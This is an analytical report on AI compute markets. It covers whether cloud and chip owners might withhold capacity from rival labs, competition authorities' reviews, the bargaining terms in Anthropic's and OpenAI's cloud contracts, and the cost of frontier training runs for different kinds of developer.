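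Amazon, by contrast, would gain almost nothing by withholding capacity from Anthropic. It would lose the rent Anthropic pays, and few of Anthropic's customers would switch to a model from Amazon's less advanced lab.

But Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, which could give it a reason to withhold chips from Anthropic's competitors. A cloud company with no model of its own might own 20% of lab A and refuse to supply lab B. For each customer who moved from B to A, the cloud company would recover its rental profit, provided A rented the extra capacity from it, and would also get a fifth of A's new profit. With the invented numbers used earlier, refusing would be profitable only if about 80% of B's lost sales went to A. This seems unlikely, and Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of Trainium.

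Owning a custom chip can be a reason to supply labs. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company valued its partnership with a major lab partly because it kept the lab from training only on a competitor's chips. One participant in a partnership also estimated that joint work on chip design had improved the chips' performance for the price. Amazon and Google want their chips to compete with Nvidia's, which would be harder without leading labs as users.

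Microsoft has less to gain or lose by withholding capacity from rival labs. Its in-house lab isn't among the leaders, and nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier labs. It also owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in one quarter.

Nvidia doesn't sell a leading model, so it can't win a lab's customers by withholding chips from the lab. It might favor buyers that avoid other suppliers' chips, which is the subject of the inquiries into Nvidia, but it makes money whichever lab comes out ahead. This weakens the dispersal claim, because a lab that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's becomes more dependent on a supplier that, unlike Nvidia, has a reason to weaken it as a model developer.

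### Would the labs be weakened?

No single cloud company could shut down Anthropic or OpenAI by withholding capacity. Anthropic gets capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and OpenAI also has at least five suppliers. If one supplier withheld capacity, each lab could replace a good part of it, so the supplier would probably lose money.

Replacing withheld capacity would take time and cost more. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026, and that Anthropic might be paying a large premium for SpaceX's data centers. A lab that lost a gigawatt of TPUs would also have to adapt its software for the replacement chips. Labs release new models every few months, so a delay of several months could matter a good deal. Anthropic has said it fears being deprioritized.

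A small lab with one supplier is much easier to harm. A chip owner would gain very little by withholding capacity from it, since the lab has few customers to lose, but in a shortage the owner would also give up very little. Small labs are therefore more likely to lose capacity because the owner is indifferent to them than because it is trying to weaken them.

### What competition authorities have done

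The FTC's staff report is the most detailed official study of these relationships. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The FTC used its legal power to demand internal documents, which the companies supplied through September 2024.

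The staff warned that a cloud company might limit computing power for labs other than its partner. They also warned that a partnership could tie a lab to one cloud and so keep competing clouds from growing. They wrote that whether either would harm competition depends on what substitutes exist and how strong competition is among clouds and among labs.

They were also concerned that cloud partners, which can see a lab's finances, customer usage and infrastructure needs, could use this information to develop competing products. A chip owner that knew when a lab was about to run short of capacity would also know when withholding it would hurt the lab most.

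The report doesn't find that any company withheld capacity to harm a rival. It states that it isn't a formal legal or economic analysis, and it makes no judgment about illegal conduct. Its evidence predates Anthropic's largest contracts and the time when Google began selling TPUs.

The report may have had little influence in the United States. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported only part of it, and Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later. That August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, called the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

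European authorities have gone further on cloud computing in general. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. But in July 2025 it concluded that competition among clouds wasn't working well, and an inquiry group recommended that the authority consider special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' clouds should fall under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The British inquiry dealt mainly with obstacles to switching clouds, such as fees for moving data and Microsoft's software licenses, and didn't propose rules on how a cloud company should divide scarce AI chips between its own lab and its customers.

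## Bargaining between AI labs and the clouds that supply them

The clouds decide for themselves how to divide scarce chips, so a lab depends on the terms it can negotiate. These depend largely on its outside option, the best deal it could get elsewhere if the negotiation failed. According to premise E4 of the entrenchment claim, labs without comparable chips become dependent on the companies that have them. This holds only for labs with poor outside options. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which had to publish many of its supply terms before listing its shares in November 2026.

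### How outside options set the price

A cloud company won't rent out capacity for less than it costs to provide, or for less than another customer would pay. A lab won't pay more than the price of similar capacity elsewhere plus the cost of moving its software there. A deal is possible at any price P between these limits:

C ≤ P ≤ A + M

C is the lowest price the cloud will accept, A is the price elsewhere and M is the cost of moving. The formula doesn't determine where in this range the price ends up. John Nash's 1950 bargaining model splits the gain equally if the two sides are otherwise in the same position, which puts the price at the midpoint.

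Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab wants a gigawatt of capacity for five years, which would cost one cloud $9 billion a year to supply. A second cloud offers the same computing power on a different chip family for $12 billion a year. If the lab's software runs only on the first cloud's chips, moving would cost the lab another $3 billion a year, including sales lost while its models were delayed.

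| Case | Cloud's lower limit | Price elsewhere | Cost of moving | Lab's upper limit | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab can use one chip family | $9 billion | $12 billion | $3 billion | $15 billion | $12 billion |
| Lab can use both | $9 billion | $12 billion | 0 | $12 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Lab can use both, but chips are scarce | $13 billion | $18 billion | 0 | $18 billion | $15.5 billion |

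Being able to use the second chip family saves the lab $1.5 billion a year, even if it never rents a chip from the second cloud. Keeping its software working on both families costs, say, $0.5 billion a year. That cost is about the same for a small lab, but the saving is proportional to the capacity a lab rents. With these numbers, a lab that needs less than a third of a gigawatt would lose money by maintaining the second family. More kinds of chip therefore improve the bargaining position of large labs more than that of small ones.

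In the last row, another customer would pay $13 billion for the first cloud's chips, and the only free capacity elsewhere costs $18 billion at short notice. Software that runs on both chip families still helps the lab, since the midpoint would be $17 billion without it, but the lab pays far more than before.

Anthropic was in a similar position in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity, about half of its bill for computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic named this spending and a charge for matching employees' donations as the two main reasons why an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter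 had become a loss of $567 million in the third.

### Hold-up

The lab in the example can choose between the two clouds before it writes any software. Once it has built everything around the first cloud's chips, leaving would cost it $3 billion a year, so the cloud can ask for up to $15 billion instead of $12 billion at the next renewal. Economists call this hold-up, which happens when one side invests in something that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other side then demands better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a classic account of it in 1978. A lab that expects this may avoid the cheaper chip, or insist before it starts building that the price be fixed for many years.

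Investing in software for captive chips is riskier for a lab than investing in software for merchant chips, because the lab can use software written for a captive chip in only one company's cloud. Oracle's plan to rent out TPUs from 2027 should make TPU software a safer investment.

A lab can also take advantage of a cloud company. If the company builds a data center of several gigawatts for one lab, the lab could demand a lower rent once the building is finished, knowing that few other customers need so much capacity in one place. A take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay a minimum sum whether or not the lab uses the capacity, protects the cloud company against this. A lab that makes such a commitment hasn't necessarily bargained badly, because it may have got a lower price or earlier delivery in return. The prices Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers are secret, so outsiders can't tell how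 good a bargain it made.

### Moving a model between TPUs, Trainium and GPUs

How much of the $3 billion moving cost is realistic depends on what the lab has to rewrite. Any of these chips can load a trained model, which is a large file of numbers, but the code that makes the model run fast is much harder to move. Engineers tune the most important routines to one chip's memory and circuits, and divide the model among chips to suit the connections between them. Google links thousands of TPUs into a single system, for example, while Nvidia's fastest connections join the 72 GPUs in a rack.

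Labs can divide inference between chip families more easily than training. Each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and answers queries without waiting for the other copies, so a lab can put some copies on TPUs and others on GPUs and shift customers between them gradually. In a training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Splitting one run between two families would leave the faster chips waiting for the slower ones, and the two might round numbers differently. A lab can more easily change families between one model and the next. It often has the chance to do so, but the new supplier needs to have a whole connected site available, not just some spare racks.

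Anthropic has gone further than most labs in making its work portable between chips. Forlini reports that it has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs. Anthropic told investors that this took "years of significant investment". The company was selling shares when it gave this description, which doesn't compare speed or cost on the different chips. But Anthropic serves Claude on several chip families every day, which is good evidence that a large lab can make inference portable.

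Anthropic's experience is also good evidence that portability takes continuous work, since a lab has to test a separate compiler for each kind of chip it uses. In September 2025, Anthropic's engineers explained three faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. Two of them affected only its TPUs. In one case, the TPU compiler carried out some steps of a calculation in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so the steps could give different results for which word fragment was most likely to come next. Claude then sometimes dropped the most likely fragment. The engineers fixed this by using a slightly slower method.

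Smaller companies have moved individual models much faster. Reactor, for example, got one running on Trainium in a couple of months. But a model also has to run efficiently. If it uses 20% more chip time on the new chips, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on capacity loses $2 billion a year until its engineers close the gap.

There is less evidence about training. Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", which suggests that it doesn't treat its suppliers as interchangeable for training. Most of its computing goes to research and development, which includes training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the part that served customers at less than a third of an $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026. Research also includes a great deal of inference, because models generate many of the examples they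 learn from. More than a third of the total may therefore be fairly easy to move between suppliers, but the rest probably isn't.

### What Anthropic has signed

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It amended the document on November 2 and 10. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments and dates from the first amendment, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the SpaceX contracts.

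| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does so |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does so; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
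| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) confirms that the exit rights for the three clouds were still in the November 10 version. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. For example, if it had spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion for capacity it hadn't used.

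The three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate. The minimums would therefore make Anthropic pay for unused capacity only if it shrank or moved a large part of its work elsewhere.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are its most flexible. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, after which it would pay about $3.1 billion a month, more than its average monthly minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. From the spring of 2027, either side can end the contracts with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could cut costs quickly if its sales disappoint. But this supply is also its least secure, because SpaceX has its own lab and could want the GPUs back, and 90 days isn't long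 to move so much work elsewhere.

Anthropic expects to buy more TPU capacity, from Google and others, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125–150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. It also has the five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom described earlier.

### Why the totals range from $276 billion to $901 billion

Press reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend, mainly because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives three totals. Downing's headline gives $800 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total from the latest amendment.

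| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $389.9 billion | The same three, with Google at its October figure of $114.5 billion, plus the maximum for SpaceX | Kahn |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed contracts plus the $125–150 billion estimate for later TPUs | Forlini |
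| $671.5 billion | Signed contracts for computing power at face value, including maximums but not data center leases | AIStockWire |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $800 billion | TPU and GPU contracts | Downing |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | EconoTimes |

Kahn's $750 billion is almost exactly the sum of the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of chip leases and the upper estimate for later TPUs, so it probably combines those three figures. Forlini dates the $417 billion to a single day in December 2025, but some of it must be later, because Anthropic signed its current Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts in 2026.

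About half of the $900.9 billion, $451.2 billion, is for leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started by September 30. Anthropic can end some of these leases, and others depend on conditions, such as whether the landlord gets a permit. The payments run until 2045, with about $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Spending on later TPUs may add to the total, because Anthropic leaves the estimate for it out of its table of commitments.

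AIStockWire's breakdown is more useful for judging how firmly Anthropic is committed to its suppliers than the totals above, which don't measure this. It classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though even these can be ended for a breach, and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

### Suppliers that own shares

In March 2026, Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030. The additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Google can postpone it if Anthropic misses the targets. In April, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion. Amazon releases each step when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under their commercial contracts. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon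 partnership* (2026) gave Amazon's additional amount as up to $20 billion when the companies announced the deal.

These conditions make it more expensive for Anthropic to leave Amazon. If it moved work to another supplier and missed a milestone, it would have to replace $5 billion of financing as well as adapt its software. That would have been a serious problem for Anthropic in 2024, but it is a much smaller one now because the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and then raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

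The contracts cap Amazon's ownership of Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Amazon's cap has already kept $6.2 billion of older loans from converting into shares, which would have taken it above 12%. But each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps don't give Anthropic much protection. The limits on voting probably matter more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries almost no voting rights, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

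A supplier that owns a large stake in a lab also has a reason to treat it well. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. If worse terms lowered Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion on paper, while the minimum spending averages $11 billion a year. At that level of spending, Amazon would have to roughly double its prices to make up the loss within a year.

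### Anthropic's warning and its plan for its own data centers

In the S-1, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might "prioritize their own compute needs". It added that they could use what they learn about its business and capacity needs in their own plans. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that a supplier has done either to Anthropic. But Google and Microsoft have told their own investors that their internal needs come first.

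Anthropic has responded with a program called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to make up a growing share of its investment in computing power. Partners find the land and electricity and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the equipment inside them. It began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026, and the rent over five years totals $125.2 billion before interest.

Leasing data centers directly takes the cloud company out of the chain between the chip and the lab. Anthropic then decides what runs in the building and doesn't compete with cloud customers or the Gemini team for space. It still needs a chip supplier, though, and if the racks hold TPUs, it depends on Google for the next generation of chips and much of the software. Google may also back some of the leases financially. Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report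 in June 2026 that Anthropic had discussed such support. At that point, Anthropic had preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt of capacity.

The length of the leases could matter more in the long run. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases last five. When the first chip leases end, Anthropic will still have a site with electricity, which is what new chips need most. It could then seek bids from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD to fill the same building, or use a chip of its own. Some of the cooling and wiring would have to change, but the supplier of the old chips would have less bargaining power over Anthropic than a cloud company that owned the site.

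### OpenAI has many landlords

OpenAI started from a weaker position than Anthropic because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. The two companies then agreed to give Microsoft a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company and committed to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

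OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for its restructuring, so Microsoft could ask for a lot in return. But Microsoft also had reasons to let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere, because it was short of capacity and couldn't have built everything OpenAI wanted. OpenAI gained that freedom partly by promising to keep buying from Microsoft.

OpenAI used to depend on Microsoft, which received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its products), as calculated by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's new contracts are spread much more widely. The amounts below come from AIStockWire's ledger, except that the Amazon figure is calculated by subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the ledger's $248 billion total for the two labs.

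| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 41% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 34% |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | 19% |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | 6% |

The ledger leaves out some of OpenAI's supply, including the Ohio site that Nvidia guarantees and an October 2025 agreement to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. For inference, OpenAI also uses chips from Cerebras, which are unusually large and answer queries very fast.

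OpenAI has rented mostly Nvidia GPUs from Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave. It can bargain with each by threatening to move to another, since moving wouldn't require rewriting much software, but all three have to pay Nvidia's prices. Anthropic, by contrast, began with only two large suppliers, each with its own chip. It could bargain over the price of the chip itself, but leaving either cloud meant changing its software.

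OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming more alike in the chips they use. OpenAI has added Trainium, AMD and Cerebras to its GPUs, has a chip of its own, and reportedly plans to buy TPUs. Anthropic has added Nvidia's GPUs through Microsoft and SpaceX. Forkast reports that Anthropic will also get 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs from the first half of 2027, and that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in it. AMD's willingness to pay both labs, in shares or cash, to use its chips makes it a better outside option than it would be at its list prices, and Google and Amazon may have to take that into account.

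It is much harder to tell how firmly OpenAI has committed itself. It had no public S-1, and the documents AIStockWire collected don't disclose whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts. The remaining $42.4 billion is partly cancelable. Anthropic may look more constrained only because it had to publish its terms.

### Alternatives that a lab has already given up

Supporters of the dispersal claim can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI each buy from at least five companies and use three or more kinds of chip. In the invented example, adding one chip family lowered the price by $1.5 billion a year. Custom chips created several of these alternatives. Without TPUs and Trainium, Anthropic would have had to buy nearly all its computing power from Nvidia, AMD or companies that rent out Nvidia and AMD chips.

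However, a lab loses the use of alternative suppliers once it has committed to paying one cloud. Suppose the lab in the example signs a take-or-pay contract at $10.5 billion a year, and two years later another cloud offers the same capacity for $7 billion. If the lab accepts, it pays $17.5 billion a year until the first contract ends. The lower offer therefore gives it no leverage over the first cloud, unless that cloud also wants the lab's next order.

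A lab's bargaining power depends heavily on how much computing it still has to buy, and Anthropic currently keeps needing more. If its quarterly bill quadruples over the next year, as it has recently, it will spend about $100 billion in that time. Its existing commitments for the period, $70.7 billion, would cover roughly 70% of that, though payments and costs don't fall in exactly the same months. Anthropic could offer the other $30 billion to whichever supplier has the best terms, and a supplier that treated it badly on an old contract would risk losing part of a much larger future order.

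If Anthropic's growth stops, the bargaining advantage shifts to its suppliers, because it has little new business to offer and still owes the minimum payments. Its own customers are much less committed. According to Kahn, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and as of June its customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth. That lowers the risk but also helps explain why Anthropic ran short of capacity in 2026 and had to rent so much at short notice.

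E4 therefore depends more on timing than the entrenchment claim suggests. Anthropic had good alternatives when it signed its contracts, and it will have some again in the summer of 2033, when the Microsoft and Google minimums end within about a month of each other. Until then, its bargaining position depends on whether it keeps growing. A long contract with a fixed price per chip would also protect it from hold-up during those years. If the contracts fix only the total to be spent, the supplier can raise the price of each new generation of chips, and Anthropic would get less computing power for its $121.3 billion. The published versions of the contracts don't show whether they fix the price per chip or only the total.

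### How much the suppliers need the labs

Suppliers have alternatives to lose as well. Cape Fear Advisors compare the yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic to the supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
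| Nscale | About 2,300% |

The companies with their own AI chips and clouds need Anthropic least. Losing Anthropic's business would be disastrous for Nscale, a young neocloud whose Anthropic contract is worth about 23 times its revenue, but it would barely affect Alphabet's sales. A lab's size therefore gives it the most leverage over suppliers that don't compete with it and less over Google, where the risk of hold-up is greatest.

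The comparison makes the three large companies look less dependent on the labs than their cloud businesses are. Amazon earns most of its revenue from retail, but its cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum alone equals 19% of that. Adding OpenAI's contracts could bring the two labs' share to as much as 43%. Microsoft's backlog depends on OpenAI alone to a similar degree. Cloud companies borrow and build because of these commitments, so if a lab couldn't pay, they would be left with the data centers and chips they had ordered for it. A lab in financial trouble could probably negotiate lower minimums, because a smaller payment is worth more to a cloud company than a claim against a bankrupt customer.

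Amazon has also depended on Anthropic, probably the main user of Trainium2, for the chip's success. Few other companies had software ready for it, so Amazon couldn't have found new users quickly if Anthropic had moved to TPUs. That gave Anthropic a strong bargaining position when it negotiated the ten-year contract in April 2026. Its position will be weaker at the next negotiation if by then OpenAI is running 2 gigawatts of Trainium and Amazon is selling the chips to other data centers.

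## Which organizations can train at the frontier

Labs have reached the frontier without designing their own chips. Anthropic trained frontier models on Google's and Amazon's chips before it had a chip team of its own. OpenAI did the same on rented Nvidia GPUs, and its first chip, Jalapeño, is only for inference.

Five AI data centers have held the record for computing power since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Two of them, Google's Papillion and Amazon's New Carlisle, run mainly on custom chips. The other three, SpaceX's Colossus 1, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, run mainly on merchant GPUs. SpaceX's lab also used GPUs bought from Nvidia to train its Grok 4 model, the largest training run whose size is publicly known.

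### Chip owners without a leading model

Amazon has the second most successful custom chip, but its models have lagged. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company dropped most of its Nova models in July 2026 to concentrate on a single frontier model. That model, Ergo, came out in December. Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores on 12 tests alongside other models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat Ergo on 11 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on nine. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon ran many of the tests itself, so any bias probably favors Ergo.

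Ergo does much better against other open-weight models, which anyone can download. It leads the American ones on coding, though Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, beat it on eight of the nine public tests. An analyst quoted in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) said Ergo keeps Amazon competitive but "doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon did the later stages of Ergo's training on a mix of chips that included Trainium, so even Amazon's own lab doesn't seem to rely on Trainium alone.

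Microsoft's standing is harder to judge. The head of its Superintelligence team describes self-sufficiency in AI as a long-term mission (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). In October, Microsoft's AI chief told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). But Microsoft has mostly promoted its public models on price. It says its coding model delivers 96% of the performance of Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price (Microsoft AI, 2026, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*). That is impressive if it holds up, but it would still put the model slightly behind the frontier. Maia is an inference chip, so Microsoft probably trained all of these models on merchant GPUs.

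Meta also trains its most capable models on Nvidia's chips, so Google is the only one of the four that trains frontier models mainly on chips it designed. The TPU lowers Google's costs. If the 39% saving that Google claims for Ironwood is right, DeepMind gets about 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar as it would from Nvidia's GB200. That saving can pay for many more experiments, but it only helps a lab that knows which experiments to run.

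### What a frontier run requires

The cost of renting chips for a training run depends on the number of arithmetic operations, how fast the chips actually work, and the hourly price:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this formula with a utilization of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

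Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of that size takes about 560 million chip-hours and costs $1.1 billion. The extremes of the utilization and price ranges give costs of $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. To finish in 100 days, the lab would need about 234,000 H100s, most of a site like Colossus 1. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the cost and the number of chips by up to half.

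Other estimates are lower because they count different costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, but counts electricity and wear on the hardware rather than rent. Chips are also only part of the cost of developing a frontier model. An older Epoch AI study attributed 29% to 49% of the total to research staff.

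The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest run would need 1.2 million H100s for 100 days and cost $5.6 billion at the same prices. The computing capacity of the largest data center doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. To keep up with the fivefold trend, labs would have to train for longer, use their chips more efficiently or connect several sites, and the last option suits companies that already have several. Labs now publish little about their training runs, so growth may have slowed without outsiders noticing.

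#### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a final run, a lab tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared three companies for which they could estimate both the total R&D spending on computing and the part that went to final runs:

| Company | R&D spending on computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
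| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

At these ratios, a company that spends $1.1 billion on final runs spends $5 billion to $12 billion on all R&D computing. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this range. It spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about $6 billion or more in the first half of 2026. By the same ratios, $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion of that $6 billion went to final runs, so Anthropic's largest run in those months probably cost closer to $1 billion than $5 billion.

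A lab that follows the leaders might need less computing power, because it can read what they publish, train on their models' output, or learn from them that something is possible. If so, Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese labs some way behind the frontier, should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share, but without its video models the figure falls to about 12%. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

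### Six kinds of developer

A larger custom share affects developers differently depending on how they get their chips.

| Developer | Access now | If the additional custom chips stay captive | If their owners sell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs inside chip owners, such as Google DeepMind | The parent company's fleet | More chips that the parent can assign to its lab | Fewer chips for the lab, but sales help pay for the next generation |
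| Large tenants: OpenAI and Anthropic | Long contracts with several suppliers | Plenty of capacity, much of it controlled by competitors | Chips in buildings that they lease themselves |
| Owners of merchant GPUs, such as SpaceX | GPUs bought from Nvidia | Possibly shorter waits for GPUs, and tenants who want an alternative | A second chip supplier, but more competition for tenants |
| Smaller labs | Rented capacity, usually GPUs | Fewer independent clouds if TSMC makes fewer GPUs | More clouds to rent from, unless larger labs take the chips |
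| Universities and governments | Public supercomputers and donated cloud time | More dependence on donated time | A chance to buy complete systems |
| Chinese developers | Huawei and Nvidia chips, and capacity rented abroad | Little direct change | Little change while export controls block sales |

SpaceX shows that owning merchant GPUs is enough to train at the frontier, but also that owners may prefer to rent them out. Its second site, Colossus 2, was due to reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. Epoch AI lists three users there, which are SpaceX's own lab, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Under the contracts described earlier, SpaceX can end Anthropic's rental at short notice and use the GPUs for a large training run of its own. A hyperscaler with a rental contract into the 2030s has less freedom to do this.

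#### Universities and governments

Public institutions can train useful models, but with far less computing power than frontier models require. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-eightieth of Grok 4's total. JUPITER, the supercomputer that Germany inaugurated the same year, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the whole machine for almost three years.

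Some companies already give researchers free access to their own custom chips. Google lends out TPUs, and in 2024 Amazon started a $110 million program of Trainium credits for universities. These programs are valuable for experiments, but the companies choose the projects and can end the programs.

Chip sales could make more difference to governments than to universities. One full system of 9,216 Ironwoods has a peak computing power of about 21,000 H100e, nearly as much as all of JUPITER. A government with ten of these systems could do a Grok 4-sized run in roughly 100 days, the same as SpaceX. It would still need the staff, and Google would have to be willing to sell.

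#### Chinese developers

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their leading source, mainly because Nvidia had paused its official exports. These figures exclude smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to an estimate summarized in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

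Money is also a constraint. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Amazon's Ergo on most public tests, and on two of the 12 it also beats Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So a developer can get close to the frontier with far less computing power than the leaders, at least while it can learn from them.

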